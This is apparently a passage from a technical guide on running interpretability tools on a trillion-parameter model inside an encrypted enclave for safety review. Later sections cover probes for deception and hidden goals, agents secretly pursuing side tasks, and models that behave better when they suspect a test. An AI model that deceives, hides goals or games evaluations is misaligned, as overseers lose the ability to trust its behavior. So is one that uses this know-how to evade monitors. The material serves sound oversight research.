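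Neither study trained an SAE, which differs from a language model in ways that mostly reduce the slowdown from the enclave. An SAE has two large matrices instead of dozens of layers, so a training step might need 100 kernel launches. At 31 microseconds each, the launches take 3 milliseconds, about 2% of the 140-millisecond step estimated above for an H100. If each GPU has a full copy of the 65,536-latent SAE, the GPUs must also combine 3.8 GB of gradients after every step. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured for such operations, encryption would lengthen this from about 20 to 24 milliseconds. Together, these two delays suggest a slowdown of around 5%, though the percentage would be higher on a faster GPU with shorter steps.

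A wide SAE should give each GPU its own slice of the dictionary instead of combining gradients this way. The GPUs then exchange partial reconstructions, about 117 MB per batch of 4,096, and a short list of top scores. Gao and colleagues and Draye and colleagues both split their largest dictionaries like this to save memory. In an enclave, the split also keeps encrypted traffic small.

Language-model benchmarks are least informative about SAE training when it comes to data loading, because a language model reads about 4 bytes per token, while this SAE reads 14,336. If the training loop waits for each encrypted copy, the slowdown could easily pass 5%. A separate worker thread should fetch the next batch in advance, or the whole buffer should be kept in GPU memory. Until someone has timed a few hundred steps on the actual machine, 20 to 25% is a sensible allowance for slowdown.

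Gao and colleagues used custom sparse kernels to skip the zeros in $f$, which can make training up to six times as efficient. Such kernels often choose their settings by timing several options at startup. Asad and Grunseid warn that GPU event timers are unreliable in confidential mode, so this automatic tuning can pick bad settings. It is safer to find the settings on the same type of GPU outside confidential mode and hard-code them.

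### A recipe for one layer

This plan assumes the running example on eight B200s, a VM with 2 TB of free memory, and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents, 32 of which are active per token. Koriagin and colleagues tested this level of sparsity.

1. Choose the text, including model answers and material related to the question under study. Set aside a million tokens from separate documents for testing.
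2. Record 81 million tokens during prefill, leaving out the first token of each document, whose activation is often more than ten times the usual size. This takes about 1.6 hours.
3. Keep the activations in VM memory and write an encrypted copy to disk, which takes about five minutes at 4 GB/s and protects the work if the GPUs need a reboot.
4. Remove the model from GPU memory and give each GPU a random eighth of the activations. Each one then holds 143 GB of data and 15 GB of training state, within its 183 GB.
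5. Train for a billion examples, about 12 passes, with the extra loss for dead latents. Going by the H100 speeds, this takes 1.2 hours, or about 1.5 with an allowance for confidential mode. Save an encrypted checkpoint after each pass.
6. Train again on half of the activations. If explained variance falls by less than half a point, the buffer was large enough. If it falls by more, record another 80 million and train from disk.

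Recording the activations and completing both training runs takes less than five hours, whereas running the model alone would take 20 hours if every activation were computed fresh. At 16 bits, the activations don't quite fit in the GPU memory of eight H200s. The team could store them at 8 bits after testing the effect of the lower precision, or read them from VM memory.

### Checking that it worked

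The first check is **reconstruction error** on the test tokens. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents, and the 64k SAE on Llama reached 70% with 32. Much lower explained variance suggests a fault in the data or the training, although Gao and colleagues found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

A good average error can hide serious damage to particular features or tokens. In Yeung's compression tests, the unexplained variance stayed between 13.5 and 13.7% across formats, although some formats lost far more of the original features than others. In the Goodfire experiments, the 23-fold error on tokens with unusually large activations showed up only when those tokens were measured separately. The team should also measure error separately for sequence starts and any special tokens its model uses.

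The number of active latents also needs checking in JumpReLU SAEs, because training controls it only indirectly. With the same settings and a target of 100, chanind-goodfire got 17 active latents at full precision and 70 with 8-bit optimizer averages. The difference was not visible in the training loss. In a small test, keeping the thresholds' optimizer averages at full precision mostly removed it.

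A latent is usually counted as dead if it hasn't fired in the last 10 million tokens. At this size, it is normal for a few percent of latents to be dead. If a third are dead, the SAE is effectively much smaller than planned, and the extra loss may be missing or too weak.

The most demanding check is to splice the SAE into the model. The team reloads the model, replaces $h$ with $\hat{h}$ at the chosen layer during a forward pass, and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. At 14,000 tokens per second, a million test tokens take just over a minute. Only the average loss has to leave the enclave. The owner will need to approve code that both reads and changes activations.

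How good that loss looks depends heavily on the baseline. One common score compares using the SAE with deleting the activation, and OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure. But deleting an activation damages the model so badly that almost any SAE would score well. Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

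Once the activations are in GPU memory, training a second SAE with a different random seed takes only another hour or so, and comparing the two shows which latents training finds reliably. In Yeung's GPT-2 runs, 23% of features reappeared with a new seed, rising to 42% with ten times the training. A reviewer who wants to report that the model has a "deception" latent should at least confirm that it appears with both seeds.

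### Bringing in an SAE trained elsewhere

A team can skip training if a suitable SAE already exists. Even an SAE with a million latents can be sent over the encrypted link in seconds, and nobody has to approve exporting it afterwards. The activations also don't have to be good enough to train on. Yeung found that a trained SAE gave nearly the same results on activations stored with 6 bits per value as on the originals.

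The SAE has to be trained on the same model and layer it will be used on, because directions in one model's residual stream don't have the same meaning in another's. Anyone can train an SAE for an open-weight model on an ordinary cluster, but only the owner can train one for a closed model, and the owner may already have one. An SAE from an earlier version of the model may still work after light fine-tuning, but the team should repeat the splice test on the version under review.

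An SAE supplied by the owner could lack latents for the behavior the reviewer wants to find, by accident or on purpose, and still score well on reconstruction. The reviewer can test for this by training a small SAE in the enclave on activations from text about that behavior and checking whether its latents have counterparts in the owner's SAE.

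## Running attribution over many prompts

A trained SAE or transcoder shows which latents are active on a prompt, and attribution methods estimate which of those led to the answer. The times and sizes below are for the running example and assume the model processes 14,000 tokens per second, the speed of Goodfire's Kimi K2 harvest.

### Activation patching

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model computes that Dallas is in Texas. The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should lead to "Austin", and the same prompt with "Oakland" should lead to "Sacramento". The measure $m$ is the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento". The researcher records the model's activations on the Oakland prompt, then reruns the Dallas prompt with one activation swapped for its Oakland counterpart. If $m$ falls sharply after a swap at layer 20, the original activation there carried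 information the answer depended on.

The GPUs have to hold the model, its KV cache and the activations recorded from the second prompt. These activations take 1.75 GB for 2,000 tokens at all 61 layers. Each rerun produces one 4-byte score, so a map of every layer and token takes only 488 KB.

That map is slow to compute because it needs 122,000 reruns. Changing one token can't affect earlier ones, so each rerun can reuse the KV cache up to the changed token and process about half the prompt on average. The reruns still take 2.4 hours per prompt, or nearly three years for 10,000 prompts. Patching only the last token is far faster because each rerun then processes a single token. Patching each of the 61 layers this way for 10,000 prompts would take about an hour, mostly for the initial pass over each prompt.

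### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates every swap of an activation $a$ for its counterpart $a'$ at once, by treating the model as if it were linear near $a$:

$$m(a') \approx m(a) + (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial m/\partial a$ gives how much a small change in each of the activation's 7,168 numbers affects $m$. The method takes two forward passes to get $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass to get the gradients at every layer and token. Multiplying and adding then gives the same 488 KB of scores as the full map.

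At the assumed speed, 10,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens each would take about 1.6 hours, including some recomputation described below. Research code usually runs slower than a tuned serving engine, but even at a fifth of the speed the job would finish in about eight hours.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the swap is large. If an attention head puts 99% of its weight on one token, small changes hardly affect it and the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the whole activation might redirect the head completely. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes gradient-based estimates as faster but lower in quality. A sensible compromise is to rank components by attribution patching and then check the top 50 with real reruns, which takes about seven seconds per prompt. This catches false positives but not components that the gradient missed, so the team should also rerun a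 few low-scoring ones.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs no second prompt. It scores each MLP neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient, which estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. It also treats nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers in the backward pass, so the scores of all the numbers in a layer's residual stream add up exactly to the logit being explained.

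### Why a backward pass needs so much memory

Inference keeps only the KV cache, about 140 MB for 2,000 tokens. A backward pass works through the layers in reverse and needs many of the values that inference discards. In the running example, an expert computes each neuron's activation by multiplying $u$ by a nonlinear function of $g$. The gradient for each of $u$ and $g$ depends on the other, so the GPU has to keep both.

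Matrix multiplications are easier because, if $y = Wx$, the gradient for $x$ depends only on $W$ and the gradient for $y$. Training also needs $x$ to update $W$, but attribution doesn't update the weights, so it can discard $x$.

The table estimates the storage for one 2,000-token prompt at 16 bits per value. It assumes Kimi K2's attention dimensions (192 numbers per head for queries and keys, 128 for values and outputs) and nine active experts per token.

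| Stored for the backward pass | Values per token per layer | Whole prompt, 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before each block | 14,336 | 3.5 GB |
| Queries, keys, values and attention outputs | 40,960 | 10.0 GB |
| $g$ and $u$ in nine experts | 36,864 | 9.0 GB |
| **Minimum** | **92,160** | **22.5 GB** |
| Separate outputs of the eight routed experts | 57,344 | 14.0 GB |
| Full attention patterns | 128,000 | 31.2 GB |
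| **Plain implementation** | **277,504** | **67.7 GB** |

The minimum is about 160 times the size of the KV cache, assuming that the attention code recomputes its patterns and that gradients don't flow through the router, which sets how much each expert contributes. Software that keeps extra temporary copies could use more memory than even the plain figure.

Recomputation, usually called gradient checkpointing, avoids most of this memory use. The forward pass saves only the residual vector entering each layer, 1.75 GB in total. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the GPU reruns that layer from its saved input, uses the intermediate values, then discards them. It holds only one layer's intermediate values at a time, about 0.4 GB in the lean version, so the peak falls from 22.5 GB to about 2.1 GB. Rerunning the layers adds one forward pass. With frozen weights, a backward pass needs roughly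 as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the run takes about 50% longer.

Attribution patching has to keep the residual vectors anyway, so these checkpoints take no extra memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software should also save the router's choices, which take only 2 MB. Otherwise a rounding difference could send a token to a different expert during recomputation, and its gradient would no longer match the original run.

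Attribution rarely works in a serving engine, and memory is only one reason. Engines such as vLLM turn off the operation tracking in PyTorch that a backward pass needs. They also use fused and 8-bit kernels that often have no backward version. A hook can copy activations out of such an engine but can't get gradients from it, so a team would usually load the model into research or training software instead.

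That software may be written for 16-bit weights, which would take 2,000 GB and need eight B300s. Another option is to store the weights at 8 bits and expand them to 16 one layer at a time. An expanded layer takes about 33 GB, or 4 GB per GPU on an eight-GPU server. This would let the running example fit on eight B200s, which have about 261 GB free after the earlier deductions.

No one appears to have published timings for running attribution over many prompts in an enclave. The GLM-5.1 test that McCann-Sayles and Verma describe measured only activation hooks, so a team should time a backward pass on the actual machine before promising results.

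### Attribution graphs

Patching scores each component separately. An attribution graph also shows how components affect one another, for example that a "Dallas" latent activates a "Texas" latent, which then promotes the answer "Austin". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that most current tools use.

Their method first replaces the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder. Because the transcoder is only approximate, they add an error term at each layer and token to make up the difference. They then freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalization steps at the values they had on this prompt. The effect of one latent on another is now linear, so the strength of the connection from source latent $s$ to target latent $t$ is

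$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell\to t}\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is how strongly the source is active, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector that the target uses to read the residual stream. The matrix $J$ describes how a change travels from one place to the other through attention and the residual stream. A single backward pass starting from $e_t$ gives all of the target's incoming connections, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of active latents.

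These backward passes skip the MLP blocks, because the transcoder has replaced them. This saves a lot of memory in a mixture-of-experts model. In the running example, nearly all of the trillion parameters are in the experts, which aren't needed after the forward pass. The backward passes need only the attention weights, which take about 6 GB at 8 bits.

The graph itself can be the larger problem. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active latents per token and millions of connections even for short prompts. In the running example, a 20-token prompt would have about 2,000 active latents, 1,220 error terms and 20 input tokens. A table of every possible connection into the latents takes 26 MB at 32 bits per entry. A 2,000-token prompt has a hundred times as many of each, so its table is 10,000 times larger. That is 259 GB, about as much as all the free memory on eight B200s.

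Pruning reduces the graph to something a person can read. The method of Ameisen and colleagues takes the absolute value of every connection and rescales each node's incoming connections so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, through paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the connections. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. At 12 bytes per connection, a graph with 50,000 connections takes roughly 0.6 MB.

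Pruning a graph after it is built doesn't help if the full table doesn't fit in memory. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph backwards from the output, always expanding the nodes that seem most influential so far, and stop at a fixed number of nodes. According to its PyPI page, a version of *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library for making these graphs, has a default limit of 7,500 latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same limit because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

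With 7,500 latents, the graph for the 2,000-token prompt shrinks from 259 GB to 3.9 GB. Most of that comes from the 122,000 error terms, one per token per layer. Summing the error terms across tokens within each layer would shrink the graph much further, but the researcher would no longer see which tokens the transcoder had handled badly.

Because attention is frozen, even a complete graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. The transcoder may also compute the right output differently from the original model. Researchers therefore test a graph by changing latents and rerunning the model. Hanna and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" latents in Gemma 2 2B and boosted "California" ones, and the top answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They needed large changes to get this result, multiplying the Texas latents by −4 and setting the California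 latents to ten times their original values. This is good evidence that the latents matter, but weaker evidence that the graph's connection strengths are correct.

### The size of a cross-layer transcoder

A per-layer transcoder reads and writes at one layer, so each latent has one encoder vector and one decoder vector. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads at layer 1 writes to all 61 MLP outputs, one that reads at layer 2 writes to 60, and so on. With $L$ layers, $F$ latents per layer and width $d$, the parameter counts are

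$$\text{per-layer: } 2LFd \qquad\qquad \text{cross-layer: } LFd + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,Fd$$

The $L^2$ term soon dominates, so doubling the number of layers makes the transcoder almost four times as large. The table applies these formulas to the running example with 65,536 latents per layer.

| Transcoder | Parameters | Finished, at 16 bits | Training state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, all 61 layers | 57 billion | 115 GB | 0.9 TB, or 15 GB one layer at a time |
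| Cross-layer | 917 billion | 1.8 TB | 14.7 TB |

The cross-layer version is almost as large as the model it is used to explain. Its training state would exceed the 13.5 TB of GPU memory in a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, and the team can't train it one layer at a time, as it can with the per-layer version.

Google DeepMind ran into this problem with much smaller models. Gemma Scope 2 includes per-layer transcoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The 1B model has 26 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder needs 351 decoder matrices. The 27B model has 62 layers and would need 1,953, each wider than those for the 1B model.

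To train the ones they released, McDougall and colleagues split the decoder weights across many devices. They split the data as little as possible, because devices working on different data have to combine their gradients. They also used kernels that skip inactive latents, so computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

They also initialized the new dictionary with latents from their trained single-layer dictionaries instead of random weights. They went through those dictionaries from the earliest layer to the latest, and whenever they copied a latent, they ruled out its closest matches in later layers so that the new dictionary wouldn't contain the same concept several times. This reuse cut total training time because single-layer dictionaries are easier to train in parallel. They began training the new dictionary with many latents active and reduced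 the number over 50,000 steps.

Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. With 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, it has about 20 billion parameters, roughly 20 times as many as the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, with efficient code, training a transcoder would take 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million latents and 3,844 H100-hours for Gemma 2 9B with 5 million. They trained their own largest transcoder, which has 30 million latents and is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 16 billion tokens.

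The extra parameters do make graphs simpler, because a concept that persists through ten layers can be one latent instead of ten. Suppose a per-layer set for the running example has 50 active latents per token at each layer. A 20-token prompt would then have 61,000 active latents instead of 2,000, and its full table would take 15 GB instead of 26 MB. With the usual limit of 7,500 latents, the table would take about 260 MB. Per-layer transcoders are much easier to train and store, but each graph takes more memory and more work to read.

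### The largest models traced so far

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best-known frontier model traced this way, but its size is not public. Outside researchers have mostly worked with much smaller models. Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In November, Hanna and colleagues reported using it with models of up to 14 billion parameters on one GPU. They recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. These figures are low because the library loads the transcoders' decoders from disk only when they are needed.

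Smaller projects can still run out of memory. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) at first covered only layers 0 to 5 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B because of memory limits, and the researchers later trained transcoders for the remaining layers. A graph of six layers can't show how the other 26 processed the information.

By late 2026, the largest open model traced with transcoders was probably Gemma 3 27B. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made 90 graphs for it, using prompts of 8 to 20 tokens and a limit of 100,000 active latents. At that limit, the connections between latents alone would take 40 GB at 32 bits each. The paper also covers mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base, which has about 80 billion parameters. The running example has more than 12 times as many.

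Short prompts keep these studies manageable but may misrepresent how a model handles long ones. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens could explain most of what made a neuron fire in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but not in later layers. Cutting a long conversation down to its last 20 tokens would probably remove much of what a safety reviewer wants to trace.

Building graphs from the model's own MLP neurons avoids the transcoder problem, since neurons need no extra training or weights. Arora and colleagues did this for Qwen3 32B. Researchers have tended to avoid neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues also found that models rebuilt from only the strongest neurons were less accurate than those built from transcoders.

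Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result, but after they trained one small linear correction, the neurons predicted the original model's output better than transcoders did. The corrected neurons were still worse at reproducing the MLP outputs. In the later layers of most models they tested, about half of the active transcoder latents were close copies of single neurons. Piotrowski is also a lead author on the circuit-tracer paper, so these findings don't come from a rival group promoting its own method.

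Transcoders kept a clear advantage for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases and found a transcoder latent that fired on the right phrase 76% of the time, while neurons in dense models almost never did. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20%. Neurons may therefore work better in the running example than in a small dense model, but nobody has shown this at a trillion parameters.

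### Loading transcoders over the encrypted link

Keeping transcoder weights outside the GPU is reasonable on an ordinary server, but in an enclave they have to cross an encrypted link at about 10 GB/s per GPU. If the weights start on disk, they must first be read from an encrypted drive at about 4 GB/s.

The table shows how long it takes to load all of the decoders for the running example once, using a single GPU's link.

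| Decoders | Size | Normal mode | Confidential mode | From an encrypted drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 57 GB | 1.1 seconds | 5.7 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Cross-layer | 1.8 TB | 36 seconds | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |

Reloading everything for each of 10,000 prompts would take 16 hours of transfers with the per-layer set and about three weeks with the cross-layer set. Using all eight links would shorten the transfers if the weights are in CPU memory, but not if they are on a single slow drive.

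Loading only the decoder vectors of active latents is much faster. For a 20-token prompt, the cross-layer transcoder needs about 62,000 vectors, or 0.9 GB. Copying them one at a time would take 2 seconds, but only about 0.1 seconds if the CPU first gathers them into large blocks.

The per-layer set takes 115 GB, which fits in the 261 GB left on eight B200s, so the team should turn off the library's default offloading and load the weights once. If the weights don't fit, the team can load one layer's transcoder and run every prompt through it before loading the next. That requires keeping the MLP inputs for all the prompts, which take about 175 GB for 10,000 prompts of 20 tokens.

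### Saving results for 10,000 prompts

The table compares what a study of 10,000 prompts would save. The graphs assume a cross-layer transcoder with 100 active latents per token.

| What is saved | 20-token prompts | 2,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-patching scores, every layer and token | 49 MB | 4.9 GB |
| Full graphs | 259 GB | 2.6 PB |
| Graphs limited to 7,500 latents | 259 GB (limit not reached) | 39 TB |
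| Graphs pruned to 50,000 connections | 6 GB | 6 GB |
| Total influence and count for each latent | 32 MB | 32 MB |

Full graphs for short prompts fit easily in confidential VM memory. Full graphs for long prompts are too large to store, and even the limited graphs would fill about ten large drives. Pruning on the GPU before copying anything avoids having to encrypt, transfer and store the unpruned graphs.

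Running totals take even less space. After each prompt, the enclave adds each latent's influence to that latent's total and discards the graph. Storage therefore depends on the number of latents in the dictionary, about 4 million here, not on the number of prompts. The totals can show that a "user is testing me" latent often affects refusals, but not which latents activated it or whether three odd prompts produced most of the effect. Saving pruned graphs for 100 random prompts and for the prompts with the most unusual scores would keep some of that detail in about 0.1 GB.

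The choice also affects how long it takes to export the results from the enclave. Under the earlier example limit of 100 MB per day, 10,000 pruned graphs would take 60 days to release, while the running totals would take less than a day.

Hanna and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to merge graphs for individual prompts into one account of how a model does a task, but Arora and colleagues offer a partial answer. For each important neuron, they record how much each input token contributed to it and how much it contributed to the top five output tokens. They group neurons with similar records across prompts, then have a language model describe each group. The records for a 20-token prompt with 500 important neurons take about 50 KB, so 10,000 such prompts need about 0.5 GB.

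Their work also gives the best available timing at this scale. They traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts through Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four H100s, or roughly nine GPU-seconds per prompt. Part of the speed came from keeping activations in memory and reusing them for several backward passes, which takes more memory but less time than recomputing them.

For transcoder graphs of the running example, prompt length matters more than the number of prompts. If attention accounts for about a fifth of the parameters the model uses on each token, and a backward pass from an average latent covers half the layers, the arithmetic for 10,000 short prompts would take under an hour. With 2,000-token prompts and 7,500 latents each, it would take about 12 days. Both estimates are low because they leave out launch delays and the time to load transcoders.

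### Training-data attribution

A reviewer may also want to know which training examples taught the model a behavior. One family of methods computes each training example's loss gradient with respect to the model's weights, then compares it with the gradient for the behavior. If the two point in similar directions, training on that example probably pushed the model towards the behavior.

A full gradient for the running example would take up to 2 TB at 16 bits, so these methods multiply it by a random matrix that reduces it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the comparisons. The store then takes

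$$\text{bytes} = \text{training examples} \times \text{compressed dimension} \times \text{bytes per value}$$

At 8,192 16-bit numbers per example, a million examples take 16 GB and a billion take 16 TB. Storage no longer depends on model size, but computation still does, because every example needs its own forward and backward pass. These passes use more memory than attribution patching because weight gradients depend on the input to each matrix multiplication. The software has to compress each layer's gradient before moving to the next layer.

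Once the store exists, reading 16 TB from one encrypted drive takes a little over an hour, so the team should compare many behaviors in a single read. The owner would also have to bring its training data into the enclave, and it may guard that data as closely as the weights.

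## Choosing methods for a frontier-scale model

A reviewer with one eight-GPU confidential machine can't run every interpretability method on a trillion-parameter model. The best starting point is the question they want to answer, because the methods that need the fewest resources are enough for some of the most common questions.

### Starting from the question

Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the model is lying in a particular answer. If they can collect examples of lies and honest answers, they can train a probe on them and score new answers with very little compute. The score doesn't show why the model would lie, and the probe may miss kinds of lies that weren't in its examples.

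It is harder to find out whether the model knows it is being tested, because nobody can observe what it believes. A probe can also give a score for this, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, can answer in words. Steering vectors push activations in a chosen direction, which helps show whether the model's awareness of a test changes its behavior.

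To find what caused an output, the reviewer needs attribution, followed by reruns that change one activation at a time. If the reviewer suspects that something is wrong but has no specific question, they need a method that doesn't require labels, such as an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

### Probes

The standard linear probe estimates the probability of deception from one activation $h$ as $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where training sets the weights $w$ and offset $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also tests a simpler mass-mean probe, whose $w$ is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

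*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence at large scale. It trains probes on 163,016 transcripts and tests them on models including Qwen3.5-397B and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. In most of the transcripts labeled deceptive, the model contradicts a fact from earlier in the conversation, so the label can be determined from the text alone. The probes read six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, or layers 18, 26, 33, 40, 48 and 55 in the running example. The simplest design averages separate linear probes across layers, and the most elaborate is a small transformer that combines information across both tokens and layers.

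Hollinsworth and colleagues often add a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and compare the probe's score after "Yes" with its score after "No". This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally. With the KV cache in place, the comparison requires processing only a few extra tokens per answer.

When AI agents secretly pursued a side task, the best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. The gain of one percentage point is small for someone who has to negotiate access to activations.

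A second test is stronger evidence for internal access. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them had it. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

These probes are designed to detect statements the model believes are false, not answers that are misleading but true. Only 5.5% of the training transcripts contain reasoning, which is a concern for a model that reasons at length.

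A detector can also have a high AUROC but miss many positives at low false-alarm rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 57% of the deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-alarm rate, and 19% at a 1% rate. If those rates held for 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them deceptive, the 2% threshold would flag 57 deceptive transcripts and 198 honest ones, so a probe is better for choosing which transcripts to examine than for deciding whether they are deceptive.

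That probe also needed no access to the model that produced the transcripts. The researchers replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through a small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read the open model's activations. A reviewer could do the same on an ordinary server before asking for enclave time, though this can't reveal information found only in the closed model's activations.

Probes for test awareness look promising on smaller models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), rewritten prompts pushed a model's own answers about its situation below chance, but a probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the information remained in the activations.

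### Steering vectors

A steering vector can use the same difference of averages as a mass-mean probe. The researcher averages activations from prompts that mention a test, subtracts the average from matched prompts that don't, and adds a multiple of the resulting vector $v$ while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away from doing so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies this effect in six open models of up to 49 billion parameters.

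Steering can show whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one test-awareness vector led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior" and fewer mentions of tests.

However, pushing activations in almost any direction can change behavior. The UK AI Security Institute tried Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, which has roughly 745 billion parameters. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that vectors from unrelated contrasts, such as the placement of a book, changed the model's rate of blackmail as much as the test-awareness vectors did. Smith's article is an AI-generated summary, so a team should check the institute's own account before relying on the details. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, by contrast, random vectors of matched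 size reproduced none of the effects of steering Llama 3.1 8B. Unrelated but meaningful contrasts may be a harder control to pass than random vectors, so a study should include both.

Control vectors need little memory, at 0.87 MB for all 61 layers, but the model has to generate new answers for each control. A study with 1,000 prompts, 500-token answers, one steering vector, ten controls and an unsteered baseline would generate 6 million tokens. This would take 40 minutes at the 2,500 tokens per second that Asad and Grunseid measured on a smaller model, but could take about three hours if steering forces the engine into eager mode.

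### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made their oracles from copies of the model under study. They trained each copy with LoRA, whose small set of added weights is called an adapter. The question to the oracle includes placeholder tokens. After an early layer, the software adds a recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

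$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives $v$ the same magnitude as $h$, whichever layer $v$ came from. The oracle then answers in words, for example by naming a secret the model was hiding.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and tasks that involved guessing the text around an activation. Training took 10 H100-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 H200-hours for Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. On models that hid a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the gap was smaller, 59% to 52%.

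An oracle can give confident answers that are wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of text inversion, where the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that. An answer such as "the model thinks this is a test" may then reflect only that the prompt reads like a test. Some fine-tuned oracles also miss particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so a negative answer is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

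Answers to two-choice questions are easier to check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives an oracle activations from three depths and asks whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The paper asks the question with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favor whichever comes last, and compares the logits for the two answers.

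An oracle suits an enclave because it can share the studied model's weights, so only the adapter has to be added. In the running example, a rank-16 adapter would take well under 1 GB if it covered only the attention matrices and about 20 GB if it covered every expert. A newer recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) feeds activations from every layer to the oracle, for up to 2,048 tokens. In the running example, these activations take up 1.8 GB per transcript and can stay on the GPUs.

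Training the adapter requires a backward pass, so the estimates here count three passes per token. The 65 million training tokens that Karvonen and colleagues used would take about four hours at the running example's serving speed of 14,000 tokens per second, or about 20 hours at a fifth of that speed. Nobody appears to have published an oracle for a model known to have a trillion parameters.

### Natural-language autoencoders

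A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that give a close reconstruction. The text therefore plays the role of an SAE's list of active latents.

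The reward does not require the text to be readable. Early runs without a warm start sometimes produced garbled text that still reconstructed the activations well, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. Their finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in activations.

Their most relevant result concerns test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They read descriptions of 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed test awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate on ordinary coding transcripts was 4%, so rates just above 5% are weak evidence of test awareness. However, the rate fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic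 or steered the model away from test awareness, as it should if the measure is valid.

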